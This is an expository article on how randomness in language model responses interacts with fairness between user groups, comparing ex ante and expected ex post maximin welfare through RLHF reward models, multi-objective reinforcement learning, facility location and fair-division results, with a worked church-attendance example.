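# Ex ante and ex post welfare for stochastic language model policies

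## How a language model policy produces random answers and how group reward is measured

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually chooses its answer partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different replies. This complicates efforts to make a model treat groups of users fairly. A model could give two groups with opposed views the same chance of a reply that suits them, even though every reply suits one group and fails the other. Economists call a judgment about each party's prospects before the outcome is known *ex ante*, and a judgment about what each party actually got *ex post*. Welfare economists have long disagreed about which of the two should decide whether a risky choice is fair, and the methods developers now use to train language models have revived the dispute.

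### From a prompt to a random answer

A user types a *prompt*, and a language model returns a *response*. The model builds the response from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The software then picks one token, appends it and repeats. *Sampling* means picking the token at random, in proportion to these probabilities.

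Sampling a response token by token is exactly equivalent to drawing a complete response from a probability distribution, as *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. One can therefore analyze fairness in terms of whole responses and ignore the individual tokens. A model's *policy* is the rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and the distribution for any one prompt is a *lottery*. The policy is *stochastic* if it gives positive probability to more than one response to the same prompt.

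A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the limit is *greedy decoding*, which always takes that token and involves no draw. Most models use temperature sampling, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. But developers can't always control the temperature. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature that a developer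 sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, but this doesn't solve the fairness problem. If the first token determines which of two answers follows, and the model gives one a probability of 51 percent and the other 49 percent, greedy decoding gives everyone the more likely answer.

A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because the load on the server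 changes how the hardware groups its calculations, and therefore how it rounds them. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 responses were the same. This kind of randomness is a side effect of engineering, and nobody chose its odds. The lotteries that matter for fairness are the ones that training puts into the policy.

### How comparisons between answers become a reward

The part of training that bears most on groups is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, a developer trains a language model that can follow instructions. Next, people called annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. Finally, the language model answers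 many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the developer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

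$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. The developer finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. In the last step, the developer trains the policy to maximize the expected reward of its own random responses minus a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. The standard training target is therefore already an average over random responses.

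This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. This does little harm when people mostly agree, but when they don't, the result tends to reflect the larger group's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the pooled choices of two groups with different tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the first group's choices 66.8 percent of the time and the second group's 70.4 percent. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 71.6 percent and 42 percent, so the model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than random guessing would.

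Their remedy was to fit a separate reward model for each group. The method assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats, so group membership need not be known in advance. It then trains one policy for everybody to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls this the "de-facto framework" for fairness between groups with different preferences.

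### Three averages in one number

A *group reward* is a number for how well a response serves a group. A group's expected reward under a policy is more complicated than it sounds, because it contains three averages. Write r_i(x, y) for the reward that response y to prompt x gives to person i. For a group g and a policy π, the expected reward is then

$$R_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{i \in g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,\big[\,r_i(x,y)\,\big]$$

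where each E stands for an average: over prompts x, over members i of the group, and over the responses y that the policy may draw.

Group reward averages over responses, members and prompts, and each average can hide poor results. If a member is equally likely to get a response worth 1 or a response worth 0, her expected reward is 0.5, though half the time she gets nothing of use. A group of ten also averages 0.5 if nine members have an expected reward of 0.55 and one has 0.05, and that one member's average reward stays low however often she asks. Similarly, rewards of 0.6 on four equally common kinds of prompt and 0.1 on a fifth average 0.5, but a user who asks only the fifth kind has an expected reward of 0.1.

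Only the first of these problems comes from sampling. The tenth member and the fifth question would fare just as badly under greedy decoding. The average over members is also easy to overlook, because it is often taken before anyone computes a reward. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference between two responses as the share of its members who prefer the first, so the group's reward model does not represent members individually.

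How much this leaves out depends on how alike the members are. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, looked at 1,394 people who had scored model responses from 0 to 100. Some squeezed their scores into a narrow band, some spread them widely, and some started from a higher baseline. For each person Raj fitted a slope and an offset to convert a reward model's output into that person's scores, pulling the estimates toward the population average where a person's own ratings were a weak guide. This cut the prediction error by 8.58 percent compared with a single slope and offset for everyone. Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could do the same job. The only effect to survive correction for multiple tests was that of gender on the offset, and it accounted for about 1.8 percent of the variation. Groups drawn along demographic lines would therefore be quite mixed,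 at least in how their members use a rating scale. (Whether they are as mixed in what they want from an answer is a separate matter.)

### The sum, the minimum and the assumption behind both

A *welfare function* combines the groups' rewards into a single score. The two that matter most here are the sum, which is associated with utilitarianism, and the minimum, which is the reward of the worst-off group. Choosing the option with the highest minimum is called *maximin*. Chakraborty and colleagues based their training objective on maximin.

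Halpern and colleagues give an example in which utilitarian and maximin welfare rank responses differently. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. If each half is treated as a group, the group rewards sum to 4 for both responses, so the responses tie under utilitarian welfare. The lowest group reward is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the first is better under maximin.

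Both verdicts require a unit of reward to mean the same thing for both groups, and maximin also requires their zero points to match. If someone adds 2 to every reward of the second group, the one that got 1, the first response is worth (2, 4) and the second (3, 3). The sums still tie, at 6, but the second response now has the higher minimum. If someone instead doubles the second group's original rewards, the responses are worth (2, 4) and (3, 2), and the sums no longer tie.

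Reward models do not give groups a common zero or a reliable common unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change them. A developer who fits one reward model per group therefore gets an arbitrary zero for each, and the minimum reward across groups depends on those zeros. The units are not reliably comparable either, because larger differences in reward correspond to more consistent choices, and people differ in how consistently they choose. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a model with an extra parameter for each annotator's consistency. But if each group also has its own reward function, a developer cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a group's choices are consistent because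 its members choose carefully or because they have strong preferences.

Theorists often fix the scale by convention, which is convenient but is not a measurement. For example, Halpern and colleagues keep every annotator's rewards between 0 and 1 in part of their analysis. If each group's worst response counts as 0 and its best as 1, a group that barely cares about a question gets the same range as a group for whom the answer matters a great deal. In the example below, rewards are assumed to be comparable between groups, so a reward of 0.4 means the same for either group.

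### One question, three answers

Suppose a parent types, "My fifteen-year-old doesn't want to come to church anymore. What should I do?" Parents in group 1 regard worship as a family duty, while parents in group 2 regard faith as the teenager's own choice. The message doesn't indicate which group the parent belongs to. The model has three possible responses. Response A advises the parent to keep church as a household rule and explains how to do so kindly. Response B advises letting the teenager stay home and explains how to keep the peace with relatives. Response C outlines both views, suggests a long talk and recommends neither course.

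| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

C is a *compromise response* that serves every group moderately but none fully. It gives each group a reward of c, here 0.4. If the model must always give the same response, A or B maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards, while C maximizes the minimum.

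A lot depends on c, which is hard to estimate from comparisons. Suppose the groups are equal in size and every parent reliably picks the response that is better for him or her. For any c between 0 and 1, group 1 ranks the responses A, C, B and group 2 ranks them B, C, A. Every pair of responses splits the parents evenly, so a compromise worth 0.4 produces the same data as one worth 0.9. Halpern and colleagues mention richer kinds of evidence that can help measure strength of preference, such as how long an annotator takes to choose.

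A stochastic policy can also choose A or B with equal probability each time the question comes in. This gives each group an expected reward of 0.5, while C gives each group 0.4 for certain. If c were above 0.5, C would be better for both groups. At 0.4, parents in both groups can expect more from the random choice, but each answer it produces gives one group a reward of 0, which C never does.

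## Welfare of expected rewards and expected welfare of realized responses

We can identify the worst-off group after averaging each group's reward over the possible responses, or within each response before averaging. The two procedures use the same rewards and probabilities, but they disagree about whether the coin flip between A and B or the compromise C does more for the worst-off group.

### Three measures of how the worst-off group fares

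Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and let r_g(y) be the reward of that response for group g. *Ex ante welfare* averages each group's reward over the responses and then takes the lowest average:

$$W_{\text{ante}}(p) = \min_g \sum_y p(y)\, r_g(y)$$

*Expected ex post welfare* finds the lowest group reward for each response and then averages over the responses:

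$$W_{\text{post}}(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, \min_g r_g(y)$$

The *support* of a lottery is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. The *support-wise minimum* is the lowest reward that any group gets from any response in the support:

$$W_{\text{supp}}(p) = \min_{y:\,p(y)>0}\; \min_g r_g(y)$$

A policy satisfies *support-wise fairness* if every response in its support is fair. If "fair" means that no group's reward is below some chosen level, then the support-wise minimum must be at least that level.

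| Policy | Ex ante welfare | Expected ex post welfare | Support-wise minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip has an expected ex post welfare of 0 because the lowest reward is 0 under both A and B. For a policy that always gives the same response, there is nothing to average, so all three measures are equal.

The measures always come in the same order. For any response, the lowest group reward is no higher than the reward of any particular group h. Averaging over responses shows that expected ex post welfare is no higher than group h's expected reward. This holds for every group, including the one with the lowest expected reward, so expected ex post welfare never exceeds ex ante welfare. Expected ex post welfare is also an average of each response's lowest reward, and an average can't fall below the smallest number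 in it. Therefore

$$W_{\text{supp}}(p) \;\le\; W_{\text{post}}(p) \;\le\; W_{\text{ante}}(p)$$

Ex ante welfare and expected ex post welfare are equal exactly when one group is worst off, or tied for worst off, in every response in the policy's support. For example, suppose a policy chooses A or C with equal probability. Group 2 is worst off under A, with a reward of 0, and ties with group 1 at 0.4 under C, so both measures equal 0.2.

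If welfare is the sum of the groups' rewards, the gap disappears altogether, because the order of two sums does not matter:

$$\sum_g \sum_y p(y)\, r_g(y) = \sum_y p(y) \sum_g r_g(y)$$

The coin flip between A and B has an expected sum of 1 and C has a sum of 0.8, whether one calculates ex ante or ex post. The choice between the two therefore matters only for welfare functions that are not simple sums. Ex ante welfare is at least as high as expected ex post welfare for every concave welfare function, a class that includes the minimum and most others that favor equality. This follows from Jensen's inequality, as Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

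### Why a single response can maximize expected ex post welfare

The ex post welfare of a response y is its lowest group reward, w(y). Expected ex post welfare is the average of w(y) under the lottery, so it is linear in the probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a policy that always gives the response with the highest w(y) does at least as well as any lottery. A lottery ties with it only by mixing responses that share the highest value. In the church example, w(y) is 0 for A and B, and 0.4 for C. Expected ex post welfare is therefore 0.4 times the probability of C, and moving probability from C to A or B lowers it.

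This conclusion hardly depends on how good the compromise is. Suppose C gives each group a reward of c. The coin flip's expected ex post welfare is 0, so C scores higher on that measure whenever c is above 0, even if it is only 0.01. The coin flip has higher ex ante welfare whenever c is below 0.5. The measures therefore disagree whenever c is between 0 and 0.5, and comparisons between responses may not reveal whether c is in that range.

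Ex ante welfare is not linear. A and B each have an ex ante welfare of 0, but an equal mixture of them has 0.5, so maximin over expected reward can select a lottery.

Linearity also makes expected ex post welfare easy to use in ordinary training. A developer can score each response by its lowest group reward and use that score in place of the usual reward. The trained policy would probably still be stochastic because, although always giving one response can maximize the welfare term, the KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping the reference model's other responses.

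A developer who trains on many prompts faces the same choice again, because they can take the minimum over groups before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose a policy always sides with group 1 on questions about church and with group 2 on equally common questions about school. If the stakes are the same, both groups have the same expected reward over all prompts, even though the policy is deterministic and every answer fails one group. Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging reveals these failures, because it counts only the reward of the group that each answer fails.

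Language model researchers have used both orders. *APPA* (2026), which describes a method for aligning a model with several groups, uses a fairness index that compares the groups' rewards on each question before averaging over questions. (The index is 1 when all groups get identical rewards, so it measures equality, not how well the groups do.) *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead bases the fairness of a stochastic policy on each person's expected utility over the statements the policy might produce.

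### The same choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and receives rewards along the way. The total over one run, or *episode*, is the *return*, and later rewards often count for less. In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, each reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as speed and energy use. A *scalarization function* u turns the list of returns into one score, just as a welfare function combines the rewards of groups. There are two ways to apply it to a random return R:

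$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big]$$

SER stands for *scalarised expected return* and ESR for *expected scalarised return*. SER is ex ante welfare and ESR is expected ex post welfare when the objectives are groups, an episode is one complete response, and u is the minimum.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example in which the two criteria rank two policies differently. An agent chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one that gives (0, 3). The safe action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). The scalarization function multiplies the two returns. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, the total return equals the reward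 per step. The safe action then scores 1 on both SER and ESR. The risky action has expected returns of (1.5, 1.5), so its SER is 2.25, but one of its two returns is always 0, so its ESR is 0. Using the minimum instead of the product gives the same rankings.

Both policies in this example are deterministic, since each always takes the same action. The randomness comes from the environment, which determines where the risky action leads. With a language model, the randomness is part of the policy, so a developer can remove it. The formulas are the same in both cases.

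Roijers and colleagues suggested SER when the same user runs a policy many times, so that returns add up, and ESR when each episode serves a different user. At the time, they knew of no work in their field that used ESR. Fan and colleagues later adopted ESR, with an example almost the same as the church question. One policy yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always yields slightly less than 0.5 for each user. Their welfare function was *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the users' returns. It is 0.5 for the first policy's expected returns but 0 in every episode. They chose expected welfare to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in every episode.

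That choice made the computation harder. Fan and colleagues proved that maximizing expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. Their proof uses an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time, so that each episode is a complete allocation. By contrast, an efficient method exists for maximizing the Nash welfare of expected returns. Linearity implies that some single episode is best for expected Nash welfare, but the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length, and finding the best one can be very difficult. The number of possible language model responses also grows exponentially with length.

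*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a third criterion, *returns of scalarised rewards*, which applies the scalarization function even earlier, at each step, and then adds up the results. Its example is workers who handle toxic substances. A single large dose can cause immediate harm, while a month's total exposure and average exposure over years can each cause other kinds of harm. The three criteria agree if the function is linear, but otherwise they can favor different work schedules. If a language model receives one reward for a complete response, applying the minimum at each step gives the same result as applying it to the whole response.

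### What agents learn under each criterion

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, trained agents under both criteria and compared their behavior. They start with three actions that have returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and score them by adding the logarithms of the two returns. Choosing the first and third actions with equal probability gives expected returns of (5, 5). This mixture is the best policy under SER, where it scores log 25 and the middle action scores log 16. Under ESR the middle action is best, because it still scores log 16 and the mixture scores only log 9.

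Kim and colleagues then define an objective that lies between the two, called *balanced scalarized return*. It applies one function to each return within an episode and another to the resulting averages:

$$\text{BSR}_\alpha = \sum_i u_\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u_{1-\alpha}(R_i)\big]\Big), \qquad u_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}, \quad u_1(x) = \log x$$

The objective is equivalent to ESR when α is 0, where the logarithm applies within each episode, and to SER when α is 1, where it applies to the averages. For the three actions above, the middle action is better when α is below 0.5, and the mixture is better when α is above 0.5. They tie at α = 0.5 because the function within episodes is then based on square roots, and the average of √9 and √1 is 2, the same as √4.

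In one experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a taxi that serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The taxi can carry one passenger at a time, and each episode lasts 50 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The policy trained for ESR consistently served both groups within an episode. The policy trained for SER served only group 1 in some episodes and only group 2 in the others, so it achieved balance only on average. This variation between episodes came from the policy's own choices. As α rose from 0 to 1, the taxi served just one group in more episodes.

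To do well under ESR, the agent must also track what each group has already received. In one example, the taxi had served group 1 three times by the middle of an episode. The ESR policy switched to group 2, while the SER policy continued with group 1.

A second experiment placed an agent in a maze with three goals, where it earned more of each kind of reward the closer it stayed to the matching goal. The table shows averages over three training runs.

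| Objective used in training | ESR score | SER score | Sum of the three average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 6.79 | 10.15 | 86 |
| Balanced, α = 0.5 | 4.72 | 11.14 | 120 |
| SER | −0.19 | 12.81 | 214 |

The SER policy collected about two and a half times as much total reward as the ESR policy, but its returns for each goal varied much more between episodes. Balancing the goals within each episode reduced total reward because the agent had to spend time traveling between them. (The reduction is smaller in the church example, where the rewards sum to 1 under the coin flip and 0.8 under C.) In the maze, the balanced objective fell between the other two. In the taxi task, the balanced policy with α = 0.5 had an ESR score of 0.19, much closer to the SER policy's 0.11 than to the ESR policy's 1.20. A developer who wanted a moderate amount of balance within episodes would therefore have to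 find a suitable α by experiment. These were small simulated tasks that did not involve people talking to a language model.

### When the rule makes the draw and when nature does

Theorists also compare the two orders in facility location problems, where a planner asks people where they live and then chooses a site for a facility. Each person wants the site to be close, and nobody should be able to reduce their expected distance to it by lying. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, compare the maximum expected distance with the expected maximum distance. The inequality reverses because longer distances are worse, so the expected maximum distance is never below the maximum expected distance.

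Suppose two people live at −1 and 1 on a line, and a planner chooses a location. The midpoint is 1 away from each person. If the planner instead flips a coin between their homes, each person's expected distance is still 1, but one person always has to travel 2. The coin flip therefore matches the midpoint on maximum expected distance but is twice as bad on expected maximum distance. The table shows the best ratios that a truthful rule can guarantee, relative to the lowest possible maximum distance.

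| Setting | Maximum expected cost | Expected maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plane | between 1.09 and 1.598 | between 1.605 and 2 |
| Many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

The proven gap in the plane is tiny, from 1.598 to 1.605, though the bounds allow a much larger one. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026) also derives the lower bound of about 1.605 for expected maximum cost when there are many people.

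In all these results, the planner introduces the randomness. Randomizing can help even under expected maximum cost. On the line, the best deterministic rule that gives people no reason to lie guarantees only a ratio of 2, and a lottery improves this to 1.5. A planner who knew where everyone lived would choose the midpoint, but a rule that always picks the midpoint rewards people for exaggerating their locations. This is consistent with the fact that a single response can always maximize expected ex post welfare, because the argument from linearity assumes that the developer knows the groups' rewards and can choose any response.

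A lottery also need not favor anyone. For two people in the plane, Nguyễn and colleagues describe a draw that discourages lying. The two homes are at opposite corners of a square, and the draw picks one of the other two corners. Both sites are equally far from both people, so the draw doesn't change who is worse off, and the maximum expected distance equals the expected maximum distance.

In an example from *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026), the randomness comes from nature. Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two grounds each yield 5 tons of both fish. For each kind of fish, the unexplored third ground independently has a 0.01 probability of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds none. If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, and neither envies the other beforehand. Afterward,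 neither envies the other only if Sam's ground has salmon but no tuna, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If each instead gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies Sam beforehand. But the unexplored ground has no tuna with a probability of 0.99, in which case neither envies the other afterward.

The chance that an outcome is fair differs from expected ex post welfare, but here both measures rank the two divisions the same way. Suppose welfare is the smaller of the two catches. When Sam gets only the unexplored ground, ex ante welfare is 10 tons, expected ex post welfare is 0.1 and the support-wise minimum is 0. When each fisher has a known ground, all three are 5. The fishers don't randomize in either division. They can choose who bears the uncertainty, but they can't remove it by choosing a deterministic rule.

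Igarashi and Oh also prove that ex ante and expected ex post Nash welfare are equal, where Nash welfare is the product of the two catches. Their proof relies on the catches being independent. Two groups' rewards from the same model response are not independent, because the response determines both. For the coin flip between A and B, the product of the expected rewards is 0.25, while the expected product is 0.

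### Guarantees that cover every possible outcome

"Ex post" has a stricter meaning in much of the work on fair division. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, call a lottery fair ex post only if every allocation in its support is fair. Giving all the goods to one person chosen at random gives nobody reason to envy anyone else's chances, but it fails this test. They show that a lottery can be free of envy in expectation while, in every possible allocation, any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share. Requiring every outcome to be fair therefore still allows lotteries over acceptable outcomes, and these can even out people's prospects.

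A lottery can't improve the support-wise guarantee. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) proves this for goods that arrive one at a time, in a sequence fixed in advance, and must be given away immediately. Suppose an algorithm makes random choices, and every allocation it might produce meets some standard of fairness. A deterministic algorithm can meet the same standard by giving each good to the lowest-numbered person who had a positive chance of getting it under the original algorithm, given the choices so far. The resulting allocation is one that the original algorithm might have produced.

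Nearly the same argument applies to a language model, with tokens in place of goods. Choosing any token with positive probability at each step produces a response in the policy's support, so the response's lowest group reward is at least the support-wise minimum.

Support-wise fairness is also hard to apply to language models because the standard formula for token probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, the support contains every possible response up to the length limit, including terrible ones. The support-wise minimum then has the same very low value for almost any policy.

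Chen and Long study a weaker requirement that avoids this problem. The outcome must be fair with probability at least 1 − δ. If a policy has a 99 percent chance of giving a response worth at least 0.4 to every group, and no reward is negative, its expected ex post welfare is at least 0.396. In Chen and Long's setting, no algorithm can guarantee any positive level of fairness in every outcome. But when there are many people, a randomized algorithm achieves an expected score of at least about 0.38 out of 1 on one fairness standard, which is based on each person's equal share. Randomizing helps there because the algorithm must make each choice before later goods are revealed.

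## Why maximin over expected reward favors randomized policies

For the church question, maximin over expected reward picks the coin flip between A and B, even though A and B each have a minimum of 0. The rule typically favors lotteries because they can give the groups combinations of expected reward that no single response can, and the worst-off group often does best under one of these combinations.

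### The rewards a lottery can reach

We can plot each response as a point whose coordinates are the two groups' rewards. A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.4, 0.4). A lottery's expected rewards are the average of these points, weighted by its probabilities. A developer who can use either of two lotteries can also flip a coin to choose between them. A fair coin gives expected rewards halfway along the line segment between the two, and a biased coin gives the other points on the segment. A set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points is *convex*, so the achievable expected rewards always form a convex set. In the church example, this set is a triangle with corners A, B and C.

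Without randomization, a developer can choose only policies that always give the same response, which are the corners of the triangle. Randomizing makes the rest of the triangle available, including (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between A and B. No point in the triangle has a higher minimum expected reward, because the two expected rewards never add up to more than 1.

For any list of responses, the best lottery solves a *linear program*, a problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear:

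$$\max_{p,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y p(y)\, r_g(y) \ge t \;\text{ for every group } g, \quad \sum_y p(y) = 1, \quad p(y) \ge 0$$

The constraints require every group's expected reward to be at least t, so the largest feasible t is the highest minimum expected reward that any lottery can achieve.

Some optimal lottery uses no more responses than there are groups. With two groups, the achievable set is a polygon, and the best point must lie on its boundary, since from any point inside it both rewards could still rise. Every boundary point is on an edge, and an edge joins just two responses. With three groups, the set is a solid whose surface divides into triangles, so three responses are enough, and the pattern continues for larger numbers. (Other optimal lotteries may use more. If a fourth response were worth 0.5 to both groups, a developer could mix it with A and B without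 changing the minimum.)

Adding groups can make a lottery much less attractive. Suppose each of ten groups has a favorite response worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else. The best lottery over the favorites gives each group an expected reward of 0.1, so a compromise worth 0.11 to everyone would beat it.

### An opponent who weights the groups

The same problem can be written as a game. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then gives each group a weight w_g, with the weights adding up to 1, to make the weighted average of the groups' expected rewards as low as possible. The opponent will put all the weight on the worst-off group, so the weighted average will equal the minimum. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever the policy gains the opponent loses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the result is the same if the opponent has to choose first:

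$$\max_p \min_w \sum_g w_g \sum_y p(y)\, r_g(y) \;=\; \min_w \max_y \sum_g w_g\, r_g(y)$$

The right-hand side has no lottery in it because, once the weights are fixed, the weighted reward is linear in the probabilities, so a single response is always among the best replies. In the church example, the opponent chooses equal weights, which give A and B a weighted reward of 0.5 each and C 0.4. Any other weights would raise the weighted reward of A or B above 0.5, so 0.5 is the lowest value the opponent can force.

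The equation also shows which responses the lottery mixes. The lowest expected reward can't exceed the weighted average, which can't exceed the weighted reward of the best response. At the solution, the first and last are equal, so all three are. An average equals its largest value only if every value with positive weight is that large, so the lottery can include only responses that tie for best under the opponent's weights. C falls short at 0.4, so it gets no probability. Likewise, every group with a positive weight must be tied for worst off.

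The weights identify the responses to mix, but they don't give the odds. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem with an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Solving for the weights gives one half each and the correct maximin value. But an agent that then takes the best action under those weights may take the first action every time, which leaves the second objective with nothing. Their remedy is a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With a bonus of strength α, the first two actions each get a probability of

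$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}$$

which approaches one half as α approaches zero. The three-action example that Kim and colleagues use has the same feature: with equal weights, the actions worth (9, 1) and (1, 9) tie with each other and with every mixture of the two.

Maximin over expected reward favors a lottery because randomizing can raise the lowest average reward. This argument doesn't assume that a chance of a good answer is itself a kind of fairness, which was the economist Peter Diamond's reason for favoring such a coin flip.

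### How good the compromise has to be

Suppose C is worth c to each group and has a probability of q. Splitting the remaining probability equally between A and B is best for the worst-off group, because an uneven split would lower one group's expected reward. Each group then expects

$$qc + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

This is linear in q. If c is below 0.5, it falls as q rises, so the best policy always flips the coin. If c is above 0.5, the best policy always uses C. At 0.5, the coin, the compromise and every mixture of them are equally good. A compromise worth 0.49 and one worth 0.01 therefore lead to the same policy, although the first would be much better than the second for whichever group loses the coin flip.

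The odds are even only because the two groups gain equally from their favorite answers. Suppose the only responses are A, worth (1, 0), and B, worth (0, 0.5). If the policy chooses A with probability a, group 1's expected reward is a and group 2's is 0.5(1 − a). The minimum is highest when these are equal, at a = 1/3, which gives each group an expected reward of 1/3. With a fair coin, group 2's expected reward would be only 0.25.

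The group that gains less from its favorite answer gets that answer twice as often. This may be reasonable if group 2 really gains little from B, since more frequent good answers make up for smaller gains. But the same numbers could come from a reward model that scores group 2 on a scale half as wide. The choice of units would then have lowered the probability of the other answer from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the parents' opinions were the same.

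The choice of units can also determine whether the best policy randomizes. Suppose the compromise C is worth 0.6 to both groups, so the best policy always gives C. Halving all of group 2's rewards makes B worth (0, 0.5) and C worth (0.6, 0.3). The best policy then gives C with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, and each group's expected reward is 0.375. Moving the zero point can change the best policy too. If 1 is added to all of group 2's original rewards, group 2 is never worse off than group 1, so the best policy always gives A.

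### What the KL penalty adds

With a KL penalty of strength β and a reference model p_ref, the maximin objective becomes

$$\max_p \min_g \sum_y p(y)\, r_g(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The opponent can still go first, because the penalty does not depend on the weights and the objective remains concave in the probabilities. Fix the weights, and let s_w(y) be the weighted reward of response y. Define a new lottery

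$$p_w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s_w(y)/\beta}}{Z_w}, \qquad Z_w = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s_w(y)/\beta}$$

where Z_w makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p_w into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z_w - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_w)$$

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if p and p_w are identical, so p_w is the unique best reply to the weights. The opponent then chooses the weights that minimize log Z_w. The penalty resolves the problem Park and colleagues found, since the weights now determine the odds.

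In the church example with a uniform reference, the opponent still chooses equal weights by symmetry. The table gives the result for c = 0.4.

| β | Probability of A and of B | Probability of C | Each group's expected reward | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.498 each | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 each | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.34 each | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 0.33 each | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

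At β = 0.1, the policy fails one of the groups completely about 84 percent of the time. A stronger penalty raises the expected minimum, but only because this reference model assigns the compromise, C, a probability of one third. If the reference model almost never produced C, staying close to it would not help.

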